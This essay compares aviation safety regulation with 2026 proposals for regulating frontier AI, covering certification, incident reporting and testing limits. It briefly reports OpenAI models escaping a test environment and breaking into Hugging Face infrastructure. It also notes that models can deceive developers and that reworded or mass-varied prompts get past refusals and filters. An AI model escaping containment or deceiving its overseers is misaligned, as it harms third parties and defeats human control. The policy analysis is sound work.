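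Marco Conner, who works for a group that represents victims of traffic crashes, argues in Streetsblog that the difference in deaths between flying and driving comes from what political leaders accept as safe enough. This is only partly true, since the FAA also regulates private flying, which is much more dangerous than airline travel. Professional crews and controlled airspace also matter, and no government could provide them for every car trip.

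Airlines needed to become safer, even though people kept driving despite the danger. At the 1936 rate of about 10 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles, the domestic air traffic of 1996 would have killed more than 42,000 people, roughly the number who now die on the roads each year. The actual toll in 1996 was 319 passengers. A family that needs a car to get to work and school may put up with the danger, but it can usually cancel a vacation flight.

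## Which parts of the aviation system do AI proposals copy?

An airliner can't carry paying passengers until its maker proves that the design meets the rules. AI proposals that cite the FAA mostly leave out this step. They copy outside checks, incident reports and the power to withdraw a dangerous product. Under nearly all of them, though, a company can release a model without permission, and the government has to find grounds to stop it. In 2026 the US government restricted two companies' models without publishing a standard the companies could have met.

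### Anthropic's framework

Amodei published his call for an FAA-style regulator alongside the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), a legislative proposal that describes how such a system could work. The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

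Each company would write and publish its own safety framework, explaining how it evaluates the four risks and naming the officer responsible. When it released a significantly more capable model, it would publish a system card, a document describing the tests and their results. It would also publish a report at least every six months on the risks that remained despite its safeguards. An independent evaluator would read the uncensored report, examine the company's most capable models, question the company, and publish a review saying whether it disagreed.

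A government agency would check all of this for four listed violations: the company did not complete or publish the required documents; the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest; the evaluator did not have enough time or access; or the company's assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, forbid the company to release further models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

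None of these steps is a type certificate. Every company would have to certify once a year that it had followed a safety framework it wrote itself. Aircraft makers all have to meet the same published rules, and the FAA decides whether each has done so. The framework also doesn't tie the outside evaluator's review to the date of release, so the public could be using a model for months before the verdict appeared.

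One of the framework's options for preventing abuse would weaken the agency further by letting it act only on the listed violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. If the company and its evaluator both missed a danger, an official who noticed it would have no power to act. The FAA, by contrast, had the authority to correct Boeing's mistaken hazard rating for MCAS, though it didn't.

Anthropic would be stricter than the FAA in another respect. Boeing's own employees made some of the findings on the 737 MAX, whereas an AI evaluator would not be allowed to have a financial interest in the developer. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might still shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in important cases, and that a common fund could pay them. Ideally, it says, a government agency would be able to do the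 evaluations itself.

### The bill that Politico published

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic representatives had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill has the same basic parts but would make it much harder for the government to stop a model.

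The bill would let the government block a release only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The bill omits the framework's fourth category, automated research. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order a halt, and the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

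It is hard to prove that a danger is "imminent." After the first 737 MAX crash in October 2018, the FAA knew that a bad sensor could set off the same fault in other planes. It would still have struggled to prove to a judge that a second crash was about to happen, even though one followed within five months.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects reactions from people who work on AI policy. Nathan Calvin said that the agency would have to explain in detail why nothing short of a halt could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would not have to defer to the agency's judgment. The court would also have to weigh the harm to the developer, but the bill listed nothing to weigh against that harm. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but objected that the government wouldn't license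 the evaluators, who would only register and would be paid by the companies. He expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

Bullock also suggested that a company that took safety seriously might still want to limit the government's emergency powers, because a president who disliked an AI company could abuse them. Anthropic had recently faced this kind of danger. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June.

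That defends the limits on federal power better than the limits on the states. The draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June, Anthropic had written that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. The draft does not meet that condition. Anthropic later said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, The Next Web reported.

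### Other bills, and OpenAI's proposal

The main rival in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Its threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times Anthropic's, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary of commerce would license the evaluators, and the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a company's work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk." So the standard for intervening is about as high as in Anthropic's draft, but an official could act without first persuading a judge. Bullock considers the agency's rulemaking power very strong in the FRONTIER Act and almost nonexistent in Anthropic's bill. This matters for the comparison with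 aviation because without that power nobody could turn each company's private safety framework into a common standard.

An older Senate bill comes closest to requiring approval before use. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed in 2025 that the Department of Energy test the most powerful systems before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Nobody could release such a system without complying, even as free open-source software, and the penalty would be $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. But developers would only have to take part in the testing program, while an aircraft maker has to pass its tests.

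In June 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. It adds that, with only about five frontier companies, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those of a new private assessment industry.

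### Amodei's November plan

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) outlines legislation that goes well beyond his company's draft. The legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and limits on the pace of development in general.

*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a proposal that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began developing a new model or used one internally. A federal agency or a licensed private body would check the results, and auditors would stage cyberattacks to see whether someone could steal the model. The government would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

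The evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the companies. They somewhat resemble the FAA inspectors in Boeing's factories, but Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* reports that Amodei's own example is bank supervision. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop the next one. Aviation has no equivalent, because airliners can't help design new airliners.

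Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he says that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doubts that the risk assessments would be hard to game.

Critics have raised several objections to the plan. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, told Business Standard that no one can enforce capability thresholds without measurements that Amodei concedes are still in development. Bullock liked much of the essay but said the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted did none of what the essay describes, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulators don't know how to determine a model's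 future dangers, so companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval."

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each capability threshold. This requirement is close to the principle behind a type certificate, and much stricter than the test OpenAI had proposed in June.

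### Who has to prove what

The table compares what the company must do under each system with what a government must do to keep a product off the market.

| System | What the company must do | What the government must do to stop the product |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type certificate | Prove that the design meets every applicable rule | Nothing, because the plane can't enter service without approval |
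| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Test for four risks, publish the results, hire an evaluator | Identify a listed violation and, under one option, win in court |
| OpenAI's proposal (June 2026) | Submit the model to a government test | It has no power to stop a release |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Undergo audits by licensed evaluators | Find an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Test, publish the results, hire a registered evaluator | Convince a judge that a catastrophic risk is imminent |
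| Amodei's plan (November 2026) | Assess risks before development, undergo outside tests, match safeguards to capabilities | Find that a model has passed a threshold without adequate safeguards |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Take part in government testing | Show that the company has not taken part |

In aviation, the burden of proof therefore falls on the company, whereas Anthropic's framework, its draft bill and the FRONTIER Act put it on the government. Amodei's November plan moves some of it to the company, which would have to show that its safeguards had kept up with its model. In aviation, a plane doesn't fly if the evidence is unclear, but Amodei's plan is an outline, and whoever drafts the law will have to decide what happens in that case.

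Drafters of American AI licensing laws have reason to be cautious, because AI developers might have a free-speech claim that aircraft makers lack. If courts treated a model's software or its output as speech protected by the First Amendment, the government could not require a license and refuse it at will. A licensing law would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, where the government would have to justify its refusal.

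### Reporting incidents

American aircraft operators have to notify the NTSB of an accident immediately. Anthropic's framework would give AI companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the government. California already has the same deadline under SB 53, a 2025 law described in The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay."

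The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Anthropic lists four kinds: theft of a model or malicious tampering with it, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. In the most prominent AI incident of summer 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in July and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was killed or injured, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report it under Anthropic's definition.

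The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the break-in, because loss of control counts under that bill even if it causes no harm, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly and to the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for such models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events. But the EU's Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or serious damage to property, so it isn't clear that OpenAI had to tell the AI Office.

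Rules that wait for somebody to get hurt would miss close calls like those that preceded the Mount Weather and Potomac crashes.

Companies and governments have begun to propose voluntary schemes for reporting AI close calls. The most developed is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which a working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted and the Linux Foundation published. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, reviews it in *Safe for Whom?* on CircleID. He once misheard a garbled radio call, strayed into controlled airspace and reported it to NASA, which had no power to punish him and no commercial interest in what happened.

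SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. The participating organizations would run the exchange, with governments and standards bodies as "non-controlling observers." Accascina also worries that SAFE might keep findings within its membership, whereas NASA publishes its lessons for every pilot. He proposes publishing the lessons by default, with only narrow and temporary exceptions.

| Scheme | Who reports | Immunity for reporting? | Neutral recipient? |
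|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Pilots, controllers and other workers | Limited, for unintentional violations | Yes, NASA |
| Anthropic's framework | Companies | No | No, the agency that enforces the law |
| California's SB 53 | Companies | No | No, a state government office |
| EU AI Act | Companies | No | No, the AI Office, which also enforces the Act |
| SAFE | Participating organizations | No, since it has no penalties to waive | No, the participants run it |

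None of the AI schemes in the table offers both features that made pilots trust ASRS, and none clearly offers either. Murdick and Vogel's proposal for an AI "black box" comes closest, because it includes a confidential, non-punitive channel and some legal protection. The incident-sharing pilot program that Singapore's prime minister proposed in October is still at an early stage.

Immunity is harder to design for AI. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's license, but AI engineers don't have licenses, and companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity more than anything a regulator now does to them. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, thought lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies immunity after a summer of such incidents. A narrow version might still be possible, since ASRS waives only the FAA's penalties and leaves crash victims free to sue.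 An AI regulator could likewise waive fines for honest mistakes that a company reported promptly and leave claims for damages to the courts.

Flores also noted that controllers and radar operators can see a plane stray even if the pilot says nothing. With AI, the public usually knows only what the companies choose to reveal. Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself and had contained it by July 16, five days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. The framework addresses part of this problem by protecting employees from retaliation when they report concerns and by fining companies that fail to report. These measures give companies a reason to comply, but they don't give engineers the security that NASA gives pilots.

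### Who would investigate?

None of the bills and plans in the first table creates an AI equivalent of the NTSB. Under them, incident reports would go to the Commerce Department or a similar agency, which would also enforce the rules. Mukunda's proposed agency would investigate accidents, but it could end up examining a model it had approved.

Independent evaluators could do some of an investigator's work, particularly if they had the access Amodei wants. But their main job would be to judge whether a company's safety practices were adequate, and an evaluator who had approved those practices before a failure would have a conflict of interest in investigating it. Evaluators would also see only the company they were assigned to, whereas the NTSB can follow a fault from an airline to the manufacturer, the FAA and the control tower.

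The United States has already tried an NTSB-style body in computing, and the precedent isn't encouraging. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to study major hacks. The board couldn't compel testimony, and the department dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. The NTSB's independence, by contrast, is written into law.

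President Trump said in September 2026 that he was considering a 10-member committee to oversee AI safety but didn't say what it would do, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### An "ICAO for AI"

Proposals for an "ICAO for AI," such as the Regroup Playbook essay, would create an international body to set minimum standards for national regulators. As in aviation, governments would do the certifying and accept one another's results. They might agree, for instance, on how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. If the British government had tested a model properly, an American regulator could accept the result without repeating the work. Developers would avoid many separate tests, which is the certainty claim applied to AI.

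In 2023, the international relations scholar Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI. An organization would certify governments, rather than companies or models, by checking whether each country's oversight of AI met the international standard. Countries would enforce the standard by refusing to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries.

Aviation has a similar form of pressure. ICAO can't fine a government, but the FAA checks whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't add new flights to the United States. This works because an airline needs American permission to land. But a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can cross a border as a file, and people abroad can use a model over the internet without importing anything.

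The bigger obstacle is that mutual recognition requires national certificates, and no American agency now issues one for AI models. In 1944, ICAO had national licensing systems to build on, and the United States had been certifying aircraft for 17 years. An ICAO for AI could begin with something simpler, such as a shared definition of an incident. Amodei notes in his November essay that the White House has taken steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline could help in an emergency, but it wouldn't give companies common rules.

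### Models from finance and from airline operations

AI regulation could also copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit body that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA examines its members, writes rules for them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and has to approve most of its rules.

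A body like FINRA appeals for AI because the industry would supply much of the expertise and money while the government kept the final say. Amodei's June essay suggested a related "regulatory markets" approach, in which the government authorizes and inspects competing private evaluators. FINRA writes its own rules, subject to approval, whereas Amodei's evaluators would apply standards the government had set.

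AI companies have already taken a small step toward self-regulation. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord commits them to four layers of control: monitoring their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside evaluator, and a committee of independent directors. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards.

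Nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding." FINRA's authority depends on a law that makes membership compulsory, so a firm that dislikes the rules can't leave. An AI body without such a law would lose any company that found its standards expensive. Amodei, who signed the accord, wrote two months later that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," in a passage Mowshowitz quotes.

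Aviation itself offers another alternative to approval before release. The FAA requires airlines to run a safety management system. They must continuously look for hazards in their operations, decide how to reduce them, check whether the measures work, and make a named executive accountable for the system. In 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to aircraft manufacturers. FAA inspectors check whether a company's system works instead of checking every decision.

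Anthropic's framework is more like this than like a type certificate. The company writes down how it manages risk, names a responsible officer, and regularly reports its findings, and outsiders judge whether the process is sound. This approach suits a product that changes every few months and that people use in ways its makers didn't foresee. It has a weakness when a single release could do irreversible harm. For example, a company can't correct its mistake after publishing the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen.

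An airline's safety management supplements the FAA's approval of the airline and its aircraft. If AI regulators adopted safety management alone, they would be copying the part that aviation added last, without the approvals it supplements.

### The American system in 2026

On paper, US oversight of frontier models is voluntary. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that an executive order of June 2, 2026, directed the national security agencies to build a secret benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to qualify for review. The order said that nothing in it authorized "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting," according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Just Security argued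 that the president couldn't have imposed such a system anyway without a new law or some existing authority.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were already on sale. Anthropic restored them on July 1. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards apparently prompted the decision, which was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold. It calls the result "the worst version" of licensing. The Harvard Law Review found export-control law a strained basis for the action, partly because the Trump administration had repealed the rule that would have covered model weights.

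OpenAI came under pressure the same month. On June 26 it confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to trusted organizations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework but declined to publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only," and an October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the arrangement licensing in practice.

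If the framework is licensing, it lacks the published rules and legal entitlement to approval that an aircraft maker can count on. An AI developer can't read the framework, doesn't know what result would satisfy the government, and may lose permission after customers have started using the product. Companies get little of the certainty that advocates attribute to aviation's rules.

A law could replace it, but passing one will be difficult. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections, and that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. A strong bill might get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the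 House. Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reporting to Congress might attract majorities that large, so reporting, rather than certification, may well be the first part of the aviation system to become federal law for AI.

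## Can an AI model be tested as an aircraft is?

A company only has to notice that something went wrong to report an incident, but certification requires someone to test the product before release and know what a passing result means. Engineers can use a limited number of tests to predict how an airliner will behave in conditions they never tried, and nobody can yet do that for a large AI model. A model is also harder to test because people use it for almost anything and some of them attack it, and its worst failures could be too severe to learn from.

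### Predicting what no one has tested

An airliner's manufacturer must show that the wing can hold 150% of the heaviest load expected in service. Nobody then needs to test the wing at 110% or 130%, because engineers know how metal and composites bend and break.

Engineers need predictions of this kind because tests alone can't show that a failure is rare enough. If a failure has probability p in any one hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours of testing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need that chance to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/p hours without a failure. The table applies this to the FAA's limits for the four grades of severity.

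| Severity | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure-free testing needed | Time for one aircraft flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 hours | 4 months |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

Where testing falls short, aircraft makers calculate from the known failure rates of parts. AI developers can't do the same, because the numbers inside a model, called weights or parameters, don't fail one at a time at rates an engineer can look up.

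The nearest thing to a physics of AI is scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more computing power to train them. Amodei writes that more than a decade of evidence now supports these laws. But they predict a model's general ability, not which question will draw out a dangerous answer. A model may refuse a harmful request and then comply when the user rewords it, so a tester can't infer one result from another as an engineer can with a wing.

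In a January 2026 webinar for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he leads, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell asked listeners to imagine that the aviation industry had bred very large birds to carry passengers instead of building machines. When the FAA asks for safety standards, the companies reply that they can't guarantee anything because they don't know how the birds work. The birds "keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean," and the companies disclaim liability for that too. "That's the situation that we're in," Russell concluded, as quoted in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026). He suggested that training a giant black box with 10 trillion parameters may be the wrong way to build something that has to be safe.

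According to the same account, Russell wrongly said that an aircraft engine must run for 80,000 hours, or more than nine years, without failing before regulators certify it. The FAA's standard endurance test for an engine lasts 150 hours. Regulators can accept such a short test because engineers understand how engine parts wear and crack, so the correct figure supports Russell's argument better than his own does.

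Aviation didn't start with a complete understanding of the physics, either. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight within three months of each other. British investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. The lesson helped all manufacturers because metal fatigue threatens every pressurized airliner. AI researchers could also learn from failures until they have a theory, but it is much less clear that an explanation of one model's failure will hold for the next model, which the developer may train on different data by a different method.

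The best reply to Russell is that aviation has always depended on one component that nobody can predict from physics, the pilot. The FAA certifies pilots without knowing how their brains work. It tests what they know, watches them fly, requires long experience before they can join an airline, and keeps testing them afterward. Airlines also put two pilots in the cockpit. A regulator could judge an AI model the same way, by its record under supervision.

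This reply shows that a regulator can approve something it doesn't understand. But people are broadly alike, and employers have had a very long time to learn how they fail. Pilots also want to survive the flight. A pilot's bad decision endangers one plane, while a flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy. The comparison with pilots is a good reason to give models responsibility gradually and under supervision, but it doesn't justify treating a set of passed exams as proof that severe failures are rare.

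### Machine learning in the cockpit

Aviation regulators now have a version of Russell's problem, because manufacturers want to put machine learning in aircraft. Software makers satisfy the DO-178C standard by tracing each piece of code to the requirement that called for it. They can't do the same for the weights of a neural network (the kind of program behind most modern AI), because the training process sets those weights from examples that engineers choose.

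One of the usual software checks also doesn't work for neural networks. Testers of ordinary avionics software measure how much of the code their tests have run, since an unused section means either a missing test or code that shouldn't be there. In a neural network, every input passes through practically all of the arithmetic. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage while providing almost no evidence of how the network behaves. They are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, so their employers want regulators to find a way to approve machine learning in aircraft.

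The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Europe's counterpart to the FAA, has gone furthest in writing down an alternative, called learning assurance. It involves checking the data and the training, since there is no readable code to check. One example in EASA's guidance, a system that uses a camera to find the runway, can illustrate the steps.

The developer first declares an operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, such as the weather, light, distance and kinds of runway. It then collects images that cover this domain, checks that people have labeled them correctly, and looks for gaps, such as too few wet runways at dusk. It keeps some images out of training, and the finished network has to perform well on them. The developer must also estimate how much worse the network might do in service, and show that small changes to an image, such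 as camera noise, don't produce very different answers.

After that, the developer freezes the network so that it can't go on learning in flight. The developer also has to show that moving the network from a powerful training computer to the smaller one on the aircraft hasn't changed the results. If the onboard computer later changes, the developer has to work out which checks to repeat. The aircraft records data from the system so that engineers can monitor it and accident investigators can reconstruct what it did.

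In its 2024 guidance, EASA accepts that engineers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" and asks them to reduce the remaining risk by other means. An independent monitor or a conventional backup system might serve. In its newest draft, the agency treats the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that explains the draft's opening chapters. A developer that can't show which rule produced an answer can still show that it had tested the system under the conditions in which the answer came.

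This is a weaker assurance than the one it replaces, so EASA will at first accept no machine learning in software at levels A and B, where a failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. The agency cites its limited operating experience with the technology and the lack of some methods needed at those levels. The table above also suggests that testing alone would not be enough. A developer with enough recorded flights or a good simulator might collect the 300,000 hours of evidence needed where a failure would be major, but could not collect the 3 billion hours needed where it would be catastrophic, and would need a theory to make up for the missing data.

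Such a limit works only if the hazard rating is correct. Boeing mistakenly rated MCAS "major", which corresponds to level C, and a company that made the same mistake about a neural network could use it in a system where the rules were meant to prohibit it.

The FAA has started with individual products. Its first test case was a Collins Aerospace program that suggests the best cruising altitude to pilots. Collins replaced a slower conventional calculation with a small neural network. It deliberately chose a function that could do little harm, since pilots can ignore the suggestion. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and how it had collected them, and test results. The two sides then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The FAA did not lower its requirements because the network was a small part of a larger system.

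Bezzecchi and his co-authors, one of whom works for Collins, call the project a "pathfinder." It is good evidence that a regulator can approve a neural network without new legislation. It is weaker evidence about harder cases, because the network replaced a calculation that engineers already knew how to do. They could compare its answers with the right ones, which chatbot developers usually can't do.

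The two agencies also disagree about what to examine. The draft international standard concentrates on how a company develops its network, while the FAA would like more attention to the finished product. The FAA wants evidence of how closely the network's output matches the correct output, how much a slight change in the input alters the output, and whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs. AI proposals differ in the same way. Anthropic's framework mostly has outsiders judge a company's process, while OpenAI's would have the government test the model.

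### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA published its first proposed regulation on AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them under supervision, and sets general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The European Union's AI Act required the agency to align aviation rules with it. EASA says it expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety.

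Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had still not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to fields such as aircraft design and air traffic control. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the agency planned it for 2026. Neither proposal binds manufacturers yet.

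Alongside the proposal, the agency keeps a longer technical paper that it revises every few years. EASA (2026) released a draft of the third edition in June and took comments until August 12. The draft extends the paper to systems that learn by trial and error, systems that reason from explicit rules, and automation that no one monitors in real time. It also cautiously allows large language models, the technology behind chatbots, within strict limits on how much harm their failure could do.

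Until now, regulators have asked what happens when a system breaks and have given no credit for the accidents it prevents. Under the draft, an AI system that demonstrably made flying safer overall could qualify for a standard one level less strict, but never where a failure could be catastrophic. A similar rule for other AI would please developers, who often argue that delay leads to deaths, but it would require measuring the benefits as reliably as the risks.

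The draft international standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, is preparing it with SAE International, an engineering association. Their joint committee began work in 2019 and first analyzed how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI, according to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*.

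According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides prepared for an FAA meeting, the first edition of ED-324 will cover only networks that learn from labeled examples before use and don't change afterward. It will also cover only functions at level C or below, which excludes any system that could cause something worse than a major failure. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026. The page also lists a separate report on learning by trial and error, due in mid-2027.

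Aviation has made it possible to approve machine learning mostly by restricting it. The developer has to specify the network's task and operating conditions, stop it from changing, and keep it out of any function whose failure could destroy the plane. The most capable general-purpose models have no single task, and people want to use them for important work. Their developers could not accept the same restrictions without giving up much of what they sell.

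### A product without a list of uses

Regulators approve an airliner for carrying people between airports, and its flight manual sets limits on weight, speed and altitude. A pilot who exceeds those limits is breaking the rules, and the manufacturer never claimed that the plane would be safe outside them. Testers can therefore work through a list of conditions, and everyone can agree on when testing is finished.

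A general-purpose AI model has no such list. The same model may write a contract, debug software for a hospital and comfort a lonely teenager. Its developer doesn't decide on these uses beforehand and often learns of them from customers. EASA (2026) advises other aviation regulators that one of the first questions to ask about an AI system is "What should the system not be used for?" A chatbot's maker could name some of these uses, but could not list them all.

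One response is to approve specific uses of a model rather than the model itself. Under EASA's approach, a company may build a language model into a particular aviation tool, which then has an operating domain even though the model doesn't. Hospitals and banks could follow the same procedure for the systems they buy. EASA deals only with AI built for specific jobs. It writes in the June draft, as quoted by mefby, that a hypothetical machine able to do any intellectual task "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified."

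Approving uses would prevent many ordinary harms, but not the dangers that worry Amodei most. Nobody will apply for permission to design a pathogen with a model, so a regulator who wants to prevent that has to examine the model itself.

One reply is that AI tests can cover a few named dangers instead of everything. Amodei's proposal would limit mandatory testing to four. A tester doesn't need to know how a model will behave in every conversation to find out whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. If experts try hard to get useful help from the model and fail, amateurs will probably fail too. This kind of test doesn't require a theory of how the model works. It also doesn't require a list of the model's uses, because a model that lacks an ability lacks it in every use.

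The argument is strong as long as models fail the test for a dangerous ability. Once a model has that ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will stop people from using the ability, which is much harder to show. Amodei believes AI has already reached that point in cybersecurity. He writes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved that frontier models pose very real risks to cybersecurity, and that biological risks may soon follow.

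A fixed list can also be wrong. Amodei reports that this has happened several times with Anthropic's own safety policy, which the company can change whenever it likes. He writes that requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the list left out some of the biggest risks. Amodei now wants Congress to write a list into law, which he says would be much harder to correct. That is a reason to give a regulator the power to add to the list.

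When a manufacturer proposes a design feature that aviation rules don't cover, the FAA adds special conditions for it. This works because the manufacturer designed the feature and so knows about it. But AI developers sometimes discover a model's ability only after training it, so a regulator would have to look for new dangers as well as test for known ones.

### Users who attack, and tests that mislead

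Unlike the ice, lightning and metal fatigue that can destroy an airplane, people who misuse AI deliberately look for its weak points. According to Stellar Moments, Russell made this contrast in his webinar, where he compared the chance events that engineers usually plan for, such as earthquakes, with malicious users who search for vulnerabilities.

Backups protect an AI model against deliberate attack less well than they protect an aircraft against random faults. Suppose a model wrongly answers one harmful request in 100, and a separate filter misses one harmful answer in 100. If the two failures are independent, a harmful answer gets through once in 10,000 requests. With random faults, that would be a hundredfold improvement over a single safeguard. But an attacker can write 10,000 versions of the request, perhaps with a program, and have a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker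 can then reuse the wording that worked and post it online.

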